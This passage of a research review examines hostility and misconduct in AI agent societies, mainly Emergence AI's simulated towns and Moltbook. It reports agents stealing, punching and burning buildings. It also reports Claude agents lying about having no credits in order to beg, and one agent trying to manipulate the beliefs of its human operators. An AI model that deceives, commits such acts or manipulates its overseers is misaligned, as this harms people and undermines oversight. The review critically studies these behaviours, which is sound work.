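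Hostile posts could also affect future models trained on them. Brach and colleagues tested the effect of Moltbook's text in general by training Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, on the site's posts. This harmed the model about as much as training it on the same amount of text from Reddit, which is written mostly by humans. The model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1% after training on Moltbook, depending on the strength of the training, and to about 21% after Reddit. Another model rated the answers for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values. The original model scored 93 out of 100, and the lowest scores were 80 after training on Moltbook and 75 after Reddit, though the ratings varied widely.

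## Emergence World and the separate effects of model, software and operator

On Moltbook, owners chose the models and wrote the personas, and researchers could usually see neither. In spring 2026 the start-up Emergence AI avoided that problem by building five copies of a simulated town, with the same ten characters in each but different language models behind them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and prints the prompts. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. The company planned to run each town for 15 days.

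### Life in the town

The town had more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its clock and weather followed New York's, and agents could read live news and search the web. The scaffold gave each agent over 120 tools for actions such as walking, sending a message or hugging someone. Some tools worked only in certain places.

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more at regular contests, where agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask other agents for credits or steal them.

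Unlike Smallville's residents, each agent was told at the start of every prompt that it was "an advanced AI agent" and, later in the prompt, which model it ran on.

The prompts also gave agents reasons to fight. Each agent had a need called Influence, which rose when it wrote a good blog post or got a proposal accepted, but also when it asserted "social dominance" by punching, intimidating, kissing or hugging someone. In the next sentence of the prompt, agents were told that physical violence was criminal. Several personas encouraged conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", had instructions to manufacture conflict and use physical confrontations. The persona of Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, included "Take what you can". All five towns had the same personas, so these lines alone can't explain why the towns turned out differently, but they could well explain why some had so much crime.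 A town of agents like Smallville's John Lin might have had much less.

The rules were less clear than Akkil and colleagues suggest. They write that every agent saw explicit bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the main prompt they print covers only violence and theft. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, but then says to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like a stage direction than a ban. Neither the printed prompts nor the town's starting constitution seems to forbid deception or hoarding.

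### What counted as a crime

Successful punches, thefts of credits and arson counted as crimes, but threats and failed attempts did not. The targets were other agents and virtual property. A thief could take up to ten credits, and a burning building stayed closed for four hours.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
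| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, which gives 352 for the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues give 237 and don't explain the difference. Even their lower total seems to include at least one threat, which shouldn't count under their definition.

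Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but they also lived nearly four times as long. Both towns had about 46 crimes a day (683 ÷ 15 and 183 ÷ 4). The rates per action were also close, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. So the two models were about equally prone to crime in this setting, and the totals differ mostly because Gemini's town survived longer. The length of Grok's run is a little uncertain because its log covers six calendar dates. If the run lasted six days, Grok's rate would be about 31 crimes a day.

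GPT-5-mini's low count of two crimes is weak evidence that the model is peaceful, because its agents did little of anything. They cast no votes, wrote only 12 public posts in total, and died because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime, but a count of punches, thefts and fires leaves out deception, which did occur there. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' messages with their credit records and found 18 messages in which a Claude agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, while it still had some. There were seven such messages in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. These numbers are too rough for a ranking, because the same plea sent to five agents counts five times. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 messages their classifier flagged in the Claude town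 came from about six episodes.

The Claude agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes on 58 proposals in favour, which Emergence AI interprets as rubber-stamping. This resembles Isabella's habit in Smallville of rarely saying no, but the voting rule probably exaggerated the agreement. A proposal passed as soon as seven of the ten agents supported it, counting its author automatically. It therefore needed six recorded votes, and the average proposal got 5.7, so in many cases voting probably closed before the remaining agents could object.

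### What one run per model can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report a single "representative" run. They say the broad outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs there were or how large the variation was. If the Claude town was peaceful and the Gemini town violent in every run, the gap between 0 and 683 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as three survivors in the mixed town rather than none or six, could easily be due to chance.

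Agents in the same town react to each other, so ten agents are not ten independent tests. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first evening, and Anchor hit back within a minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Blackbox's punch could have led to much of what followed. For the same reason, the 683 crimes by Gemini 3 Flash agents are not independent pieces of evidence about that model.

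The results also apply only to the model versions tested. The company chose cheaper models because each town needed so many model calls, and it used a version of Grok 4.1 Fast without step-by-step reasoning. Flagship models may behave differently.

Akkil and colleagues call the model the sole experimental variable, but the towns' prompts also differed, because each agent's prompt contained the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name. Models are trained on a lot of text about themselves and their competitors, so the name might lead an agent to behave in line with its model's reputation. I expect this effect to be small, but checking would require rerunning the towns with the names removed or swapped.

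### The mixed town

The mixed town was meant to show whether an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. The table gives the share of actions that were violations.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. For Claude, the evidence is three actions by one agent. Kade, a "risk researcher" running on Claude, had watched Flora, which ran on Gemini in the mixed town, burn down its home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. The other Claude agent, Lovely, had none.

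That looks more like retaliation than a habit picked up from neighbours. Kade never faced the same provocation in the Claude town, where nobody burned down its home. The episode shows that an agent on a well-behaved model may break the rules when another agent attacks it, but Kade did not go on to steal from anyone else.

Grok's tenfold drop is larger and harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but they also describe the mixed town as having a "high-violation majority". The drop may also be due to the cast, because Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town. In its own town it also ran Anchor and Flora, who were both in the fights of the first evening. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would be fairer.

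The mixed town doesn't cleanly separate model from persona either, because each character ran on only one model. Flora and Mira, a "behaviour analyst", both ran on Gemini and together committed 216 of the 237 violations. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that violations depend on the model rather than the role. But Anchor also ran on Gemini, had perhaps the most combative persona, and committed only three. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 0.6% of Anchor's.

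### Humans in Emergence World

None of the paper's 11 indicators measured what agents said about humans. The agents could easily have discussed humans, since they knew they were AI systems, read real news and published hundreds of posts.

Emergence AI reports one incident involving people, in which Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether posts on the town's billboard could change what they thought. The company presents this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that it "did not explicitly program". However, Mira's persona included instructions to run social experiments, spread strategic information and learn to predict behaviour well enough to "engineer specific outcomes". Those instructions were about other agents, and Mira extended them to the people watching. This was an attempt at manipulation and a reason to be careful with such personas,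 but Mira made no statement against humanity.

### The platforms side by side

Emergence World differed from the earlier platforms in nearly everything that could affect hostility.

| | Smallville | Chirper.ai | AI Village | Moltbook | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2023, two simulated days | From April 2023 | From April 2025 | From January 2026 | 29 March to 14 April 2026 |
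| Agents | 25 | 32,000 to 75,000 in the main studies | 4 at first, later 27 | About 185,000 had posted or commented by October 2026 | Five towns of 10 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, then mostly open models | 19 models during 2025 | Owners' choice, mostly unknown | Four, alone or mixed |
| Author of the persona | Researchers | Users, with additions by the site's software | No fictional persona; staff set the goals | Owners, or OpenClaw's default | The company |
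| Memory | Memory stream with reflections | Past posts and short summaries of encounters | Agents' own notes | Files on the owner's machine | Event log, diary and record of relationships |
| Outside access | None | Web search | Internet and email | Depended on the owner | Web search and live news |
| Did agents know they were AI? | No, they played humans | Depended on the persona | Generally | Mostly | Yes |
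| Measure of hostility | None | Toxicity, opinions of humans, a hashtag | Negative tone in chat | Anti-human keywords, toxicity, conflict between agents | Simulated crimes against agents and property |

The memory row differs from the table by Li and colleagues, which wrongly lists Smallville as lacking "agent-level memory". The table also lists Project Sid and Chirper.ai as lacking it, although agents on both had at least a crude form of memory.

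Li and colleagues may have meant something narrower, since they call Moltbook's agents "self-evolving", and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own files, which is a real difference from Smallville. But the table could lead readers to conclude that the early agents were friendly because they couldn't remember a grudge, when Smallville's agents could.

A Moltbook agent whose owner writes no persona still gets one, because OpenClaw comes with a default. The default persona, reprinted in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and includes an instruction to have opinions and permission to disagree. When a Moltbook agent wrote about its own identity, it may have been following these lines, even if its owner had never thought about the subject.

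### Comparisons that change one thing

The platforms differ in so many ways that comparing two of them can't show whether the model, the scaffold or the operator caused a change in hostility. Comparisons within a platform are more informative, though some isolate a single factor much better than others.

| What changed | Comparison | Outcome | What else may have differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Smallville agents with and without parts of their memory | Believability of answers | Very little |
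| One sentence of the prompt | Chirper.ai agents with and without a reminder to consider others' emotions | Stated willingness to repost toxic text | Very little |
| Model | Emergence World's four single-model towns | Simulated crimes and survival | The model's name in the prompt, and chance |
| Persona | Chirper.ai agents with different backstories | Opinions of humans | Models, neighbours and users' requests |
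| Human involvement | Moltbook agents with regular and irregular posting times | Which agents started hostile themes | Nearly everything, including the effect of the outage |

The best-controlled comparisons are the least relevant to hostility toward humans. The most relevant comparison is between Chirper.ai agents with different backstories. These backstories predicted the agents' opinions of humans fairly well, but they were not assigned at random, so a user who wrote a rebellious AI, for example, may also have steered it toward certain posts.

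Li's timing method is the weakest of the five at isolating a single factor, because the agents it classed as human-influenced probably also had different personas, models and owners from the rest.

Even a clean comparison of models holds only for the personas and scaffold it used. Emergence World offered punching as a way to gain Influence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 might differ much less on a forum where agents can only write.

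### Swapping personas and models

Researchers have since varied persona and model more directly. *Behavioral Determinants* placed 13 OpenClaw agents on the live Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it in persona, four in model, and four in rules and memory settings.

The study measured the length of posts and comments, and counted phrases of disagreement such as "I disagree", "however" and "but".

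| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 |
| Persona | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 |

Personas had the widest range on both measures. An agent with the Contrarian persona used three times as many phrases of disagreement as the default agent on the same model, so an owner can make an agent much more argumentative by editing one file. Disagreement isn't hostility, but a persona that called for contempt of humans would presumably work in a similar way.

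The size of the persona effect depends on which personas the researchers chose, however. They deliberately picked very different ones, and the shortest posts came from an agent whose persona was to speak rarely. Each setting also had only one agent. The message that woke the agents differed between groups as well. The default agent and the four with different personas were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" (SOUL.md is OpenClaw's persona file), while those with different models were told only to engage with the platform. Comparing the default agent with the other models therefore changes both the model and the wake-up message.

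Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, got nearly the opposite result. They simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents with personas based on real Moltbook agents, using each one's name, bio and up to five old posts. Between runs, they rotated five open models among the personas. Unlike Emergence World's prompts, theirs never named the model. The table shows how much of the variation in the number of comments per post from other agents was explained by the model and how much by the persona.

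| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b got the most comments, and posts by Mistral's Magistral Small got the fewest. With everything else fixed, the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when run on Magistral Small.

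Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model matters more as a network becomes more diverse. Their choice of mixtures could explain part of the increase, because networks that include both the most and least popular models will show larger differences between models. Those two models, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral, appeared together in only one in ten of the two-model combinations, compared with three in ten of the three-model combinations and every four-model run.

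The two studies don't really conflict. How much a factor explains depends on how widely it varies. *Behavioral Determinants* used four extreme personas, while Roytburg and Ippolito used 43 ordinary ones from a site where many agents already sounded alike. The studies also measured different outcomes, and an agent's persona can determine what it says while its model determines how many replies it gets.

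Roytburg and Ippolito also tested whether a classifier could identify the model and persona behind a text. It identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing the persona. Its accuracy on personas ranged from nine times chance on Qwen3-32B to 22 times chance on Gemma 4 31B. If models differ this much in how strongly a persona shows, the same hostile persona could produce many anti-human posts on one model and few on another. The effect of each would then depend on the other, so no single percentage could describe either.

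Removing the persona altogether may have only a limited effect on what agents do. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that live on a simulated island. The researchers reran five of them for 30 hours without a persona file and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. The sample was small and the researchers did not measure tone, so this is weak evidence about hostility, but it suggests that the setting and the model can sustain a good deal of behaviour without a written persona.

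None of these three experiments measured hostility toward humans, but their methods would work well for measuring it. This is especially true of the rotation of models and personas, because Roytburg and Ippolito have released their code and data.

### Two percentages that do not make a trend

About 0.3% of Chirper.ai's agents used #KillAllHumans in 2023, and 0.47% of Moltbook's early posts matched anti-human keywords in 2026. These figures are little evidence of a trend, because the first is a share of agents and the second is a share of posts. Converting them to the same unit makes this clear.

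Zhang and colleagues found 646 matching posts among the posts of 27,269 Moltbook agents. The share of agents that were hostile by this measure was therefore between 0.004%, if one agent wrote all the posts, and 2.4%, if 646 different agents wrote one each. On Chirper.ai the share was 0.28% (91 of 32,000 agents), so Moltbook's was higher only if at least 78 agents wrote the 646 posts.

Chirper.ai's figure is also hard to convert to posts. If each of the 91 agents used the hashtag once, it appeared in about 0.001% of the site's 7 million posts. If they all posted an average amount and used it in every post, it appeared in about 0.28%.

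The searches weren't equivalent either, since one looked for an exact slogan and the other for a list of keywords. Chirper.ai's agents also had over a year to use the hashtag at least once, whereas the Moltbook archive covers nine days.

In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched an archive of 1,084,831 Moltbook posts, up to 9 April, for sentences that generalise about humans. They used GPT-5.1 to label the sentences and found 5,248 that judged humans' competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. About 73% of these were negative, which is some 3,800 sentences, in at most 0.35% of the posts. Most of these negative sentences concerned competence, for example by portraying humans as slow or unreliable, and an agent can hold that view of its owner without any ill will.

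Xu and colleagues also applied their measure to successive ten-day periods, which makes it better suited to detecting a trend, at least within Moltbook. The negative share was between 40% and 46% in every period. It is lower than 73% probably because it includes descriptive generalisations, which were mostly neutral. The anti-human share in Li's keyword count, by contrast, fell sharply after the site's outage. Both results can be right, because agents may have made fewer hostile remarks about humans overall while the generalisations they still made were as negative as before.
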